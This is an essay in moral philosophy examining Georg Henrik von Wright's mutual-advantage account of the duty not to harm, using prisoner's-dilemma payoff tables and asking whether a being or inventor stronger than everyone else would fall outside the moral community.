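# Whether a being stronger than all humans combined would fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage

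## What does it mean to base morality on mutual advantage?

Mutual-advantage theories of morality hold that moral rules are terms that leave everyone who lives under them better off, by their own standards, than they would be without the rules. People who refrain from robbing and injuring one another give up what they could have gained from robbery and violence, and in exchange they are safe from both themselves. On these theories, people owe one another restraint because each gains more from the others' restraint than they lose through their own.

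The idea is at least as old as Plato. As Moehler recounts in *Contractarianism*, Glaucon, a character in the *Republic*, challenges Socrates to refute what he takes to be the common view, that morality comes from an agreement among mainly self-interested people. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a careful modern version in *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). He saw that his version leaves out a being stronger than all other people together, and he accepted that result.

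### Mutual advantage and the prisoner's dilemma

Von Wright distinguishes mutual advantage from the pursuit of a common end. Two people pushing a stalled car have a common end, since both want it to move. If one person wants a roof mended and another wants a field ploughed, they have no common end, but both gain by helping each other on different days. In *Justice*, the last chapter of his published Gifford Lectures, von Wright calls such help an exchange of services and traces it to some facts about people. They are roughly equal in power, so one cannot simply order another about. They do not usually pursue a neighbour's good for its own sake, and they depend to some extent on one another's help.

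Restraint from harm fits the same pattern. A man whose neighbour has harmed him can retaliate, and two people who harm each other both end up worse off, so both can gain by leaving each other alone.

They may not get this gain. Suppose two farmers, Ada and Ben, live in a valley without police or courts, and either can raid the other's barn at night. In each raid, the raider gains 2 and the victim loses 5, because raiders break and spoil more than they carry off. The table shows the outcome of each combination of choices, with Ada's figure first.

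| | Ben refrains | Ben raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **Ada raids** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Ada does better by raiding, whatever Ben does. If he refrains, she gets 2 instead of 0, and if he raids, she gets −3 instead of −5. Ben is in the same position. So if each picks the better option, both raid and end up with −3, although both could have had 0 by refraining.

Game theorists call a choice with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners in separate cells to confess. In the standard notation, each player has four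 possible payoffs: the temptation *T* for defecting alone, the reward *R* for joint cooperation, the punishment *P* for joint defection, and the "sucker" payoff *S* for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

For the farmers, let *g* be what a raider gains from a raid and *l* what the victim loses. Then *T* = *g*, *R* = 0, *P* = *g* − *l* and *S* = −*l*, and the ordering holds exactly when *l* > *g* > 0. Each party must therefore gain from harming the other, but lose more from being harmed. If harming others brings no gain, nobody needs a rule against it. A party that doesn't lose more from being harmed than it gains from harming has no use for such a rule.

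The philosopher David Gauthier built much of his moral theory on this structure. In *Morality and Advantage*, Gauthier (1967) imagined two nations, A and B, that sign a disarmament pact. Each would be better off if both disarmed than if both kept arming, but best off if it alone cheated. When B can detect cheating, A has a prudent reason to comply, because B would respond to a violation by breaking the pact too, restarting the arms race. When B cannot detect cheating, A gains by it, because A's secret violation does not change what B does. The same is true for B. Two merely prudent nations will therefore comply only where violations can be detected, and both will do worse than if they had always complied.

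Gauthier used the case to show that a moral system can benefit everyone if everyone follows it, yet require some people to act against their own interests. Such a system requires people to tell the truth even when a lie would never be discovered, and each person gains because others are truthful in those cases too. A person who tells the truth today so that others will believe him tomorrow makes no real sacrifice, because doing so serves his own interests.

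Mutual advantage gives everyone a reason to prefer a world in which all are moral to one in which all are merely prudent, but it does not give any one person a reason to be moral. If his conduct has no effect on what others do, he does better by cheating, whether they cheat or not. Gauthier concluded that someone who demands a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. He also thought that mutual benefit was at most part of what makes a system moral, since a system could benefit everyone and still divide the benefits unfairly.

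### Contractarianism and contractualism

Contractarianism is one of two similarly named views that derive morality from agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces it to Thomas Hobbes and counts Gauthier among its leading modern defenders. Contractarians assume that people mainly want to further their own interests, and ask what rules they would accept. They argue that people would accept rules because they are vulnerable to attack by others and can produce more together than apart.

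The better a party would fare without a deal, the more it can demand, and someone facing ruin will accept almost anything. Hobbes thought life without government so bad that people would rationally hand over their right of self-defence to a sovereign. John Rawls, who criticised this kind of bargaining, described its principle as "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier tried to limit the problem by requiring that nobody enter the bargain with gains made by worsening the position of others.

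On the contractarian view, each party must also benefit from including the others, so to be included a person must be able either to contribute something or to cause trouble. This could leave severely disabled people, the global poor and animals outside justice altogether, and many critics consider that reason enough to reject the theory.

Contractualism starts from the equal moral standing of persons. Its best-known form is T. M. Scanlon's, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Whether an objection is reasonable depends on how burdens compare. I cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens me if every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily. Contractarians and contractualists both expect people to justify themselves to others. A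 contractarian does so because it gets others to do what serves his interests, whereas a contractualist wants to be able to justify himself for its own sake.

The two views can disagree sharply about the valley. Suppose Ben is now too frail to raid anyone. Ada gains nothing from a pact with him, so a contractarian who considers only raids can offer him no rule against raiding. A contractualist can argue that Ben would lose 5 if raiding were permitted, while Ada would lose only 2 if it were prohibited, so Ben can reasonably reject the permission. This argument assumes that Ada's 2 and Ben's 5 are amounts on one scale, whereas the prisoner's dilemma requires only that each farmer can rank their own outcomes.

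Von Wright does not fit fully into either camp. He mentions contracts and promises but declines to discuss them. The people in his account are united by a shared judgement that each has more to gain from never being harmed than from sometimes harming others. Like the contractarians, he thinks self-interest could be enough to make people respect one another's good. But he also describes a moral motive, the wish that everyone have the protection one wants for oneself, which he likens to Kant's idea of acting from duty.

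### Who has duties, and to whom

In *Moral agents*, Haksar (1998) distinguishes moral agents, who have duties and can deserve praise or blame, from moral recipients, who are owed consideration for their own sakes. The two groups need not be the same. Utilitarians hold that people owe consideration to animals, though animals have no duties. Kantians hold that persons are the only agents and the only recipients. Haksar doubts that anything could be an agent without also being a recipient, unless the word "agent" is used loosely to include things without feelings, such as robots and corporations.

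Under a strict mutual-advantage theory, a person owes restraint only to those whose restraint benefits him. Critics of contractarianism worry that people too weak to offer anything may therefore be owed nothing. Von Wright's case concerns someone who may owe nothing because he is too strong to need anything from others. Both problems can arise in the same situation, since whether a person can threaten or help depends on whom he is facing.

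### Duty, reason and motive

Discussions of very strong beings often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether such a being has a duty not to harm others. The second is whether, given what it wants, it has a reason to refrain that it would itself recognise. The third is whether it will in fact refrain, and from what motive.

On Gauthier's account, a man whose cheating can't be detected may have a duty not to cheat but no self-interested reason to comply. Another man may never harm anybody because he never had anything to gain by it. Von Wright remarks in *Justice* that such restraint does a person no more moral credit than restraint from self-interest. He also imagines a society of selfish people who are all kept in line by fear of punishment. They would observe their moral duties perfectly without any of them having a moral motive.

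The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anita Superson, who complains that Gauthier answers only the sceptic who asks "why should I be moral?". She says he does not answer the amoralist, who denies that there are any moral truths, or the motive sceptic, who thinks doing the right thing is enough, whatever the reason.

Von Wright denies that duties exist independently of what people want, which makes it harder to separate whether a being has a duty from whether it has a reason to comply. For him, a duty is something a person must do for the sake of somebody's welfare, and the "must" depends on what people want. A moral duty exists only so far as others impose it on a person by an effective threat of punishment, or he imposes it on himself because of what he wants. So when von Wright says that a being has no duty to refrain from harm, he is also saying something about its reasons. A contractualist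 who disagrees about the duty might still agree that nothing could force the being to comply.

### Von Wright and his book

Von Wright, born in Helsinki in 1916, was a student of Ludwig Wittgenstein and later one of his literary executors. According to the Gifford Lectures' biography, *Georg Henrik von Wright*, he took over Wittgenstein's chair at Cambridge in 1948, returned to Helsinki after Wittgenstein's death, and played a central part in developing deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. He gave the Gifford Lectures at the University of St Andrews in 1959 and 1960 under the title "Norms and Values". *The Varieties of Goodness* is largely the second series.

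Most of the book is not about morality. Its first chapter, also called *The Varieties of Goodness*, sorts the ways people use the word "good", as in a good knife, a good chess-player, good eyesight, a good dinner, or exercise that is good for one's health. Von Wright argues that there is no separate moral sense of "good" on the same level as these. Moral goodness must be explained by what benefits or harms a being, and he thinks something similar is true of moral duty. This is why he begins his chapter on justice with people who want things and can hurt one another, and tries to derive duty from that.

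In the preface to the Gifford Lectures, he describes reaching this position by resisting Kant's idea of duty and G. E. Moore's idea of intrinsic value, after each philosopher had held him "under the spell". He built his ethics instead on the good of man, which, unlike Aristotle, he understood in terms of the needs and wants of individual people. He warns that the book is not a treatise on ethics but only "contains the germ of an ethics", from which others might extract a moral philosophy, and he calls the result a first sketch. The argument about justice, which fills the last of the ten chapters, deserves to be read with that modesty in mind.

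### Someone with nothing to fear

Suppose Ada builds a barn that nobody can break into, and she can still raid Ben's. She now gets 2 if she raids and 0 if she does not, whatever Ben does. She used to prefer peace to mutual raiding, because she lost more than she gained when both of them raided, but now she prefers to have no pact.

Gauthier makes the same change to his example of two nations. A's scientists invent a missile defence that makes A invulnerable to B's weapons, and A can install it in secret. A now prefers both nations breaking the pact to both keeping it. If that had been true at the start, A would never have signed. A no longer needs the pact at all, unlike an ordinary secret cheat, who still needs it to exist and needs others to honour it.

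Ada may still leave Ben's barn alone because she is kind or has enough grain, and Ben is safe as long as that remains true. But if duties come from mutual gain, it is unclear why someone with nothing to fear from others would have any.

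## How does von Wright derive a duty not to harm?

Von Wright derives the duty not to harm from what people want and what they can do to one another. He gives two reasons why a person who could gain by harming his neighbour would have to refrain. Other people may force him to, or he may have an aim of his own that he cannot achieve otherwise.

### Having to do something

In *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, the eighth chapter of his book, von Wright describes a man walking to the station to meet a train. The man sees that he will be late unless he runs, so he has to run. Von Wright calls this pattern of reasoning a practical syllogism:

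- A person wants some end.
- Unless he does a certain thing, he will not get it.
- So he must do that thing.

The conclusion is a practical necessity, which depends on both what the person wants and how the world works. If the man sees that only running will get him there in time and still goes on walking, von Wright concludes that he no longer aims to be on time, though he may still wish to be.

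Von Wright argues that a person who simply wants not to harm others does not yet have to refrain from harming them, just as someone who runs for pleasure does not have to run. To derive a duty, he must find something else that people want and can get only by refraining.

In the ninth chapter, *Duty*, von Wright uses "duty" as a technical term for a practical necessity whose ultimate aim is the good of some being. A man who must run to catch his train usually has no duty to run, because his ultimate aim is not anyone's welfare. A man who must exercise to stay healthy has a duty to himself. Duties to others may require promoting their good or only respecting it, which means doing nothing that would be bad for them.

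A duty to others is self-imposed when a person wants someone else's good for its own sake and must therefore act or refrain from acting. A master who looks after his servant only to get better work from him has no such duty. A duty to others can also be imposed by someone else who commands it, typically to protect himself. Von Wright's example is a man who orders another not to disturb him while he works.

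These definitions rely on the idea of a person's good. As Jakola explains in *In Search of ‘the Good of Man’*, von Wright thought that each person was the final judge of his own good, though he could be mistaken about it. A man may think that a bottle of wine a day is good for him and later find that it has damaged his work and his friendships. His real good is what he would choose if he knew everything that each choice required and led to. Two people with the same knowledge could choose differently, and so have different goods.

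### Strength and command

Von Wright accepts the view that a command involves at least an implicit threat of punishment. The threat must also be effective, but it need not secure obedience every time, and the commander need not punish every act of disobedience. A big man cannot command a small man who can outrun him. A highwayman who says "hands up" gives a command, although he has no right to.

The power to command therefore depends on strength, which von Wright defines as the capacity to affect the good of others, for better or worse. One person is stronger than another if he can both help and injure the other more than the other can help or injure him. But a man may be able to do his neighbour a great deal of good and very little harm. The power to injure matters more for commanding, because a commander punishes disobedience but need not reward obedience. Von Wright admits that this may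 seem a "brutish" foundation for duties, but he accepts it as a fact.

He then relies on two facts about people. The first is that adults are roughly equal in natural strength, though parents are stronger than their young children. He sets aside the king's bodyguard when comparing a king with a subject. When comparing a man who has a rifle with one who does not, he takes the rifle away or imagines that both have one. Von Wright knows that nobody ever lived in such a state, but he defends it as a fiction that helps in studying concepts, like the fictions of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century social contract theorists.

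The other fact is that people can join forces. If *x* and *y* are alone on a desert island and *x* is stronger, *x* may become the master and *y* the servant. If *z* is there too, *x* may still rule both by turning them against each other, but *y* and *z* can most likely resist him if they act together. Joining forces can also create inequality. A ruler may be weaker than any two of his subjects and still command each of them, because others will help him punish anyone who disobeys.

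### The basic inequality

In "Justice", the tenth chapter of his Gifford Lectures, von Wright approaches the duty not to harm through the Golden Rule. The usual version of the rule is that people should treat others as they want to be treated, which assumes that everybody wants much the same things. Von Wright restates it in terms of what the other person wants, then divides it into a rule to promote other people's good and a rule to respect it.

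Von Wright thinks it is clear, without looking at any facts, that everyone would gain if everyone followed the rule to respect the good of others, because each would be safe from harm by anybody else. He finds it less clear that everyone would gain from a rule to promote the good of others, because some people demand more than others. If one man works for his neighbour without limit, the neighbour has no time to return the service. Von Wright therefore confines his derivation to the rule against harm.

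Von Wright imagines people in a state of nature who sometimes harm one another. They usually do so in pursuit of an aim that conflicts with another person's good, sometimes for revenge, and seldom for its own sake. He then supposes they come to agree that each would gain more from complete safety than from occasionally harming others. He calls this claim the basic inequality and the people who agree to it a community.

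A person's past gains may be very different from what he has to gain. A ruthless man may have gained from harming others without ever being harmed himself. To find out whether the basic inequality holds for him, von Wright compares the loss the man could expect if others harmed him whenever it benefited them with the gain he could expect if he harmed others whenever it benefited him.

Suppose that *x*, *y* and *z* each have one chance to harm each of the others. As in the valley, harming someone brings a gain of 2 and being harmed brings a loss of 5. Each would lose 10 if both of the others harmed him, and could gain at most 4 by harming them both. The basic inequality therefore holds for all three.

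Von Wright also states the inequality in a general form, with a greater good and a smaller good that meet three conditions:

- If everyone in the community gives up the smaller good, everyone gets the greater good.
- It is logically possible for one person to have both.
- If one person has both, it follows logically that somebody else loses the greater good.

Harm meets all three. If nobody harms anybody, everyone is safe. *z* can have both goods by harming *x* while the others leave *z* alone, but *x* then necessarily loses his safety.

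For von Wright, a member's share in the greater good is to escape harm from the others, and his due is not to harm them. He calls it parasitic action to take one's share without giving one's due, if another person loses out as a result. Someone who dodges the fare on a half-empty train benefits without paying, but his action is not parasitic in this sense because no other passenger loses his journey.

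Von Wright's Principle of Justice forbids parasitic action, which is taking one's share in the greater good of a community to which one belongs without doing one's part. He calls this principle the cornerstone of the idea of morality. A moral community is any community in which a basic inequality meets the three conditions. A moral duty is a duty to follow the principle within such a community, so the duty not to harm is only one example.

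This does not yet give *z* a reason to refrain from harming *x* and *y*. He gets his share if they leave him alone, and whether they do may not depend on what he does. Gauthier's two nations faced the same problem when neither could detect the other's cheating.

### Three selfish people

Von Wright calls his first solution the outer way, because it relies on pressure from other people. The table shows what each of the three gets in four cases. It assumes that *x* and *y* can together punish *z* by making him lose 5, and that they lose 1 each from the trouble of doing so.

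| What happens | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harms anybody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody harms everybody else | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Only *z* harms the others, and they do not punish him | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Only *z* harms the others, and they punish him | −6 | −6 | −1 |

Without punishment, *z* is in the same position as Ada in the valley, and does better by harming the others whatever they do.

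*x* and *y* both want *z* to refrain, since otherwise they lose their share. Perhaps neither can command him alone, but together they are stronger than he is. If *z* will not refrain without a command, *x* and *y* can get what they want only by commanding him together. With their threat in place, harming them would leave him with −1, whereas refraining leaves him with 0, so he has to refrain to escape punishment.

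But *x* and *z* have the same reason to command *y*, and *y* and *z* have the same reason to command *x*. Each helps impose on the others a duty he doesn't want for himself, so all three end up under it. Von Wright calls this "a fascinating mechanism", and it works even if all three are completely selfish. Their concern for their own safety makes it stronger. If each lost 8 instead of 5 by being harmed, *x* would have more reason to help restrain *z*, but *y* and *z* would also have more reason to restrain *x*.

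Von Wright starts with revenge and builds up to this arrangement. Suppose that people avenge only wrongs done to themselves. If *x* harms both *y* and *z*, they have a common interest in revenge, and *x* is unlikely to be stronger than both together. Von Wright calls the harm they do in return the natural punishment of evil-doing. The prospect of it deters people more reliably from harming many victims than from harming one, because if *x* harms only *y*, *z* has no wrong of his own to avenge. By issuing a command, people can threaten punishment in advance.

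The threat must be credible. When *x* and *y* punish *z*, each ends up with −6 instead of −5, and the punishment doesn't undo the harm. Two selfish people would therefore punish him only if they expected this to protect them later. The penalty must also be large enough. If *z* thinks there is only an even chance that the others will punish him, his expected loss from a penalty of 5 is 2.5, and he still expects to come out 1.5 ahead. To deter him, they would have to threaten a loss of more than 8. Von Wright does not discuss in detail what makes a threat effective.

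### Bystanders and majorities

In the three-person case, *x* and *y* need each other's help to restrain *z*, so neither can leave the work to the other. This matches the kind of co-operation that von Wright treats as basic in *Justice*, where several people want the same thing and will get it only if they all take part.

In larger groups, some people can leave the work to others. Von Wright gives the example of three men who want a result that two of them can produce. If *z* looks on while *x* and *y* work, they may command him to join in. In a town of a thousand people, however, somebody has to command the bystanders, and most people can leave that to others too. Von Wright recognises this problem. He holds that all such commanding must ultimately rest on people who have to co-operate to get something they all want, but he does not show how this would come about in a large group.

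Even three people may not arrive at a rule that protects all of them. *x* and *z* could agree to leave each other alone, harm *y*, and prevent him from retaliating. They would each get 2, instead of the 0 they would get if everyone refrained, and *y* would lose 10. Selfishness can therefore give them a reason to exploit *y* as well as to restrain him. Von Wright points out that people who join forces can subjugate their natural equals, but he leaves this possibility out of the three-person case.

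Self-interest can still favour the general rule if nobody knows which two will join forces. Suppose the three possible pairs are equally likely. Each person then has two chances in three of gaining 2 and one chance in three of losing 10, for an average of (2 + 2 − 10) / 3 = −2, which is worse than the 0 he would get if everyone refrained. The argument fails for anyone who can count on being on the winning side.

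These difficulties do not refute von Wright's claim, because he argues only that self-interest *can* make people refrain from harming one another, and that his imagined society of selfish people could exist. He also thinks that states help to prevent harm. He writes that the duty not to harm is probably the most important single concern of the laws of all states, even though a state gets its power from people's co-operation for their own ends.

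### The inner way

A person can also impose the duty on himself. Suppose *z* could gain 2 by harming *x*, who would lose 5, and *z* refuses because *x* would lose more than *z* would gain. Von Wright doubts anyone can compare the goods of two people from outside, because he thinks only a single being can weigh one good against another. So *z* must treat the loss to *x* as if it were his own. He already prefers being safe from harm to being able to harm others, and he now applies the same ranking when *x* would suffer the harm.

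Von Wright distinguishes this attitude from affection because it does not depend on a relationship with any particular person. A man may avoid harming his friend because he loves him. Even if he loved everyone he met, his restraint would still depend on his feeling for each of them. Von Wright describes the attitude as a man's love of himself in his neighbour, and he denies that it is self-interested.

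Von Wright later describes the moral motive as a will to secure for everyone the greater good that one wants for oneself. The reasoning follows the same pattern as the example of the man at the station. *z* wants everyone in the community to be safe from harm, and somebody will not be safe unless he refrains from harming *x*, so he must refrain. His restraint is necessary for everyone's safety, though not sufficient. This avoids the earlier difficulty about simply wanting not to harm, because *z* now has a further aim that requires him to refrain.

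In *Duty*, von Wright argues that unselfish aims are logically possible. He traces the opposing view, that people always act in their own interest, to a confusion. If I aim at my neighbour's welfare, the aim is mine, but it does not follow that I pursue his welfare only to improve my own. He also thinks that people often act out of affection and friendship, though he admits that he may be mistaken about human nature.

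Von Wright offers an argument for someone tempted to take his share without doing his part. If you may satisfy your wants at another person's expense, he asks, why may that person not satisfy his at yours? He calls this an appeal to a sense of symmetry. He thinks it may well persuade people, but it does not show them that justice serves some other end they already have. It clarifies what justice is, in the hope that they will want it for itself.

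A person who understands the argument and still doesn't care about others' good makes no logical mistake. Von Wright also can't say that such a person has a self-imposed duty to care, because any self-imposed duty to respect another person's good starts from a concern for that good. Other people can still impose the duty not to harm on that person through threats, if they are able to.

### Why justice may not pay

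Neither way shows that each person always does best by acting justly. If *z* harms the others and escapes punishment, he gets 4 instead of the 0 he would have got by refraining. Von Wright calls this a fearful possibility and says no logical argument can rule it out. Few people succeed at it, and not everyone could. If all three tried, each would end up with −6.

Von Wright therefore separates public from private utility. Justice is useful to the public because everyone can be safe from harm only if everyone does his duty. Injustice may still be useful to the person who commits it. If it could never benefit him, he would have to refrain for the sake of his own welfare, much as he has to look after his health. The duty not to harm would then be a duty to himself, and von Wright denies that it is one. He suggests that the idea of a last judgement at which the unjust will suffer comes partly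 from attempts to turn it into one. In a secular morality, he says, whether the unjust man prospers must remain a matter of chance.

A successful thief may still have had an imposed duty not to steal. On von Wright's view, a threat can be effective even if some people escape punishment, so the thief may have disobeyed a real command. The thief's position differs from that of someone whom nobody could effectively threaten.

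### Concepts and facts in the derivation

Von Wright derives moral duty from wants, threats and harms, without assuming any moral facts. Sajama (2014) defends a similar view of moral value in *Von Wright, Law, and Morality* and attributes it to von Wright. On this view, human actions and intentions have moral value because they protect and promote other things of value, such as usefulness, health or pleasure.

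Von Wright is partly proposing how to use the word "duty". In *Hyvän muunnelmat, analyysin muunnelmat*, Jakola distinguishes von Wright's early chapters, which mostly describe how people use the word "good", from chapters six to ten, which shape concepts that have no settled meaning. Someone who insists that a person can have a moral duty that nobody imposes may therefore be using the word "duty" differently. The proposal is still open to criticism. Jakola quotes von Wright's later view that a philosopher may fill gaps in existing usage, and adds that von Wright thought the philosopher was at fault if an account conflicted with actual usage.

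The derivation also depends on facts, especially that people are roughly equal in strength and can join forces. An early review of the published Gifford Lectures observed that in the later chapters the line between concepts and the affairs they describe becomes less clear. The three-person case shows why, since it follows from the definitions of share and due that *z*'s parasitic action deprives someone else of his share, but whether *x* and *y* can stop him depends on the facts.

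Other critics have questioned von Wright's account of a person's good, on which his idea of harm depends. Jakola reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised his treatment of the Golden Rule in a letter of January 1963. In reply, von Wright insisted that what a man wants and shuns for himself is the ultimate test of what is good or bad for him. He called this essential to his view and said that if he was mistaken, it was "a frightful mistake".

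In essays from the mid-1970s, Thomas Schwartz and Kurt Baier argued that welfare is closely tied to basic human needs. Von Wright gradually moved towards their position. In a 1982 article on the concept of need, he held that it is objectively true or false that a being is suffering, and he listed a loving and safe environment among human needs.

The change affects what counts as harm more than it affects people's reasons not to cause it. On the later view, a child who grows up without safety or affection suffers harm whatever preferences he forms. But on von Wright's account of duty, a person who could gain by causing that harm would still have to refrain only if somebody could effectively threaten him or if one of his own aims required him to.

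## Why does the man with the decisive weapon fall outside?

Von Wright expected readers to object that his account makes moral duties depend on what people happen to want. Near the end of his Gifford Lectures, he concedes that they do, in two ways. A moral duty exists only within a moral community, and even there only if a member imposes it on himself or others impose it on him. He replies that the restriction to a community, though it looks narrow, makes no practical difference, because nearly everyone has more to gain from never being harmed than from sometimes harming others. To defend this claim, he looks for someone who would be an exception to it.

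### The giant and the inventor

Von Wright starts with a giant who could treat the rest of mankind as "insignificant worms" because they could do nothing to harm him. The giant would not belong to the community. Von Wright adds that people sometimes imagine they are such giants, metaphorically speaking, and usually soon learn that they are not. A man who goes on believing he is a giant may still be wrong.

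Von Wright then asks whether a man could be in the giant's position. Logic alone hardly guarantees that every man is weaker than all the others together, he says, though we might refuse to call a being with superhuman powers a man. In his next example, a man without such powers invents a fearful weapon to which he alone has access. With it he can wipe out any number of people who oppose his wishes or intrude on his privacy, but he may be a kindly man who never wants to harm anybody. Von Wright asks whether this man could be just and moral, and declines to answer. He says only that the man does not belong to the moral community as long as he keeps his secret weapon and is aware of the superiority it gives him.

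Soon afterwards, von Wright does answer a closely related question: whether the superman, too, has a moral duty never to harm his neighbour. His answer is no. He writes that concern for human welfare from a being stronger than everyone together would be "more like an act of mercy than an act of Justice". That comes close to denying that the kindly inventor could be just. But the inventor is a man with a weapon, and von Wright moves from him to an unspecified "being" without considering whether the difference matters.

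### The membership test

A man passes von Wright's test if he could lose more from others harming him whenever it benefited them than he could gain by doing the same to them. *x*, *y* and *z* all pass, since each could lose 5 to each of the others and gain only 2.

Now suppose *z* has defences, and the others can do him only a fraction *v* of the usual harm. Each of them can make him lose 5*v*, while he can still gain 2 from each. He belongs as long as 5*v* > 2, which means *v* > 0.4. A lower *v* can represent milder injuries or attacks that succeed less often. Adding neighbours would not change the threshold if *z* and each of them had one chance to harm each other, because each neighbour would add 5*v* to *z*'s possible loss and 2 to his possible gain.

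The table applies the test to five versions of *z*.

| *z*'s situation | Loss if both others harm him | Gain if he harms both | Does he belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is an ordinary man | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| He can do others a hundred times the usual harm, but is no safer and gains no more | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Others can do him 30% of the usual harm | 3 | 4 | No |
| Others cannot harm him at all | 0 | 4 | No |
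| Others can harm him as usual, but he gains 6 each time he harms someone | 10 | 12 | No |

Great strength alone therefore does not put anyone outside the community. Von Wright measures strength by what a person can do to others, but the test depends on what others can do to him and on what he gains from harming them. Strength matters only if it makes him safer or lets him gain more from harming people.

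A weak person can fall outside the community if he has a great deal to gain by harming others. A dying man who could save himself by stealing his neighbour's medicine may have more to gain from the theft than he could lose from anything others might do to him. A beggar might also fail the test, because it counts only harm that would benefit those who do it. If nobody could gain by harming him, his expected loss is close to zero, even though anyone could kill him. Von Wright does not discuss such people, and they make it less certain that his community includes practically everyone.

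The inventor's case is more complicated than the giant's because his weapon protects him mainly by making others fear his revenge. He can injure people who attack him, but the weapon does not stop a thief from robbing him while he sleeps. If the test counts his revenge, others will seldom expect to gain by harming him, so *v* is small. If the test ignores it, he is almost as easy to harm as he was before he had the weapon. Von Wright does not say which he means, but only the first reading puts the inventor outside.

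On that reading, other people must also know about the weapon. They can't be frightened by a weapon they haven't heard of, though its owner could still use it on attackers he noticed in time. So the "secret" should be how to make or use the weapon, not that it exists.

### Two arguments for the same answer

Von Wright gives two arguments that the superman has no moral duty. One, the membership argument, follows from his definitions, under which moral duties exist only within a moral community. The superman does not belong to the community that the rule against harm defines. This leaves open whether the superman has another kind of duty, since von Wright's *Duty* defines duties to others without mentioning a community.

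The argument from motives, if it works, closes that gap. Nobody can impose a duty on the superman, because he has no fear of punishment. People could still shout orders at him, but von Wright had suggested that someone who knows his threats are useless is only venting his wishes and anger. Von Wright claims that the superman cannot impose the duty on himself either, because he cannot feel the love of man that would require him to respect everyone's good.

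The two arguments can give different results. When *v* is 0.6, *z* would lose 6 if both of the others harmed him, which is more than the 4 he could gain by harming them, so he belongs to the community. But a punishment that takes 5 from an ordinary man takes only 3 from him, so he still comes out 1 ahead if he harms both of the others and they punish him. Unless they can find a penalty that takes more than 4 from him, they cannot command him to behave as a member, even though he is one.

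Conversely, a man can have an imposed duty without a moral one, by von Wright's definitions. The last man in the table falls outside the community because he gains 12 from harming both of the others and would lose only 10 if they harmed him for their own advantage. But they might be able to lock him up for years if that were the only way to stop him, and he would then lose 20. That would give him an effective reason to obey their command, and so an imposed duty.

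Under either argument, the giant falls outside a morality based on mutual advantage, since nobody can harm him for profit or as a punishment. Whether someone less secure also falls outside depends on which argument von Wright is using.

### Does love of man require similar powers?

The claim about love of man is the weakest part of the argument. Von Wright says such love is "conditioned by the similarity of needs and wants and powers of men", but he does not explain why.

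Von Wright's restated Golden Rule allows for differences in needs and wants. Such differences matter because a person who loves his neighbour as himself treats the neighbour's loss as his own, and if *x* wanted very different things from *z*, *z* could easily misjudge what would be a loss to *x*. But a being that learned what humans want could follow the rule, however strange its own wants were.

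Similar powers seem even less necessary, because *z* can treat *x*'s loss as his own without supposing that *x* could harm him.

Power does matter to the moral motive, which is the will to secure for everyone the greater good that one would receive if one's neighbours acted in the same way. The superman's neighbours secure nothing for him by leaving him alone, because he is already safe. The appeal to symmetry is also weaker in his case. If someone asks why other people's wants should not be satisfied at his expense, he can reply that this could never happen. Von Wright describes the moral motive and love of man as nearly the same attitude, but only the definition of the moral motive refers to what a person gets from others.

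In *Beyond Justice*, Heller (1987) explicitly states a similar condition, that the golden rule of justice applies only where there is "symmetric reciprocity". If she is right, von Wright has good reason to say the superman's restraint is not justice. But it does not follow that the superman cannot care about people for their own sake.

Von Wright's examples suggest that the strong can care about the weak. In *Duty*, he describes parents as physically and intellectually superior to their young children, and says that love should be the ultimate reason parents make children do what is good for them. He could reply that parents love their own children, whereas love of man does not depend on such relationships. But many adults also refuse to hurt infants they have never met and who could not hurt them back.

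He might then point out that every adult was once an infant. *Rousseau on Health* interprets Rousseau as holding that people can cultivate pity properly only if they have experienced sickness and recognised it for what it is, which would support this reply. A being that had never been ill, hurt or afraid might therefore fail to understand what its actions did to people.

The inventor has been all of these things. Until he finished his weapon, he was as easy to rob as anyone else. He still sleeps, eats and feels pain, and only his powers have changed. If he loved his neighbours as himself the day before he finished it, von Wright's account doesn't explain why he couldn't the day after. The premise is more plausible for a being that has never been vulnerable, but even then the obstacle would be its lack of experience rather than its power.

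### The kindly inventor has a duty after all

*Duty* describes a simpler way for the inventor to acquire a duty. A self-imposed duty to others starts from a wish for someone else's good, and von Wright does not limit how strong the person with that wish can be.

Suppose the inventor wants to dam a stream to water his garden, but the dam would dry out a farm downstream. He cares about the farmer's welfare for its own sake. He can respect that welfare only by leaving the stream alone, so he must do so. He has a self-imposed duty to the farmer, although the farmer could never make him do anything.

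Kindness must involve more than not wanting to hurt people. Von Wright describes the inventor as a man who might "never want to do harm to anybody", but that could also be true of someone who had no use for other people's land or water. On von Wright's account, such a man has no duty to refrain from harm, because he has no aim that requires it. The inventor in the example does have such an aim, so he is obliged to give up the dam.

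His duty is still not a moral duty in von Wright's sense, because he and the farmer do not share a moral community. Given his definitions, von Wright is therefore right that the superman has no *moral* duty to spare his neighbours, but he would be wrong to say that a superman could not have any duty to spare them. Although von Wright addresses only moral duty, his reasons, that nobody can command the superman and that the superman cannot feel the necessary love, would rule out other kinds of duty too.

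The difference may not comfort the farmer much. The duty lasts only as long as the inventor cares about him, and von Wright denies that anyone can have a self-imposed duty to care. The same is true of an ordinary neighbour's self-imposed duties, but other people can still threaten the neighbour if he stops caring.

### Membership by agreement or by fact

Von Wright describes membership of the moral community in two ways. He introduces the community as people who "agree or subscribe" to the basic inequality, but when he discusses the giant, he includes everyone the inequality is true of.

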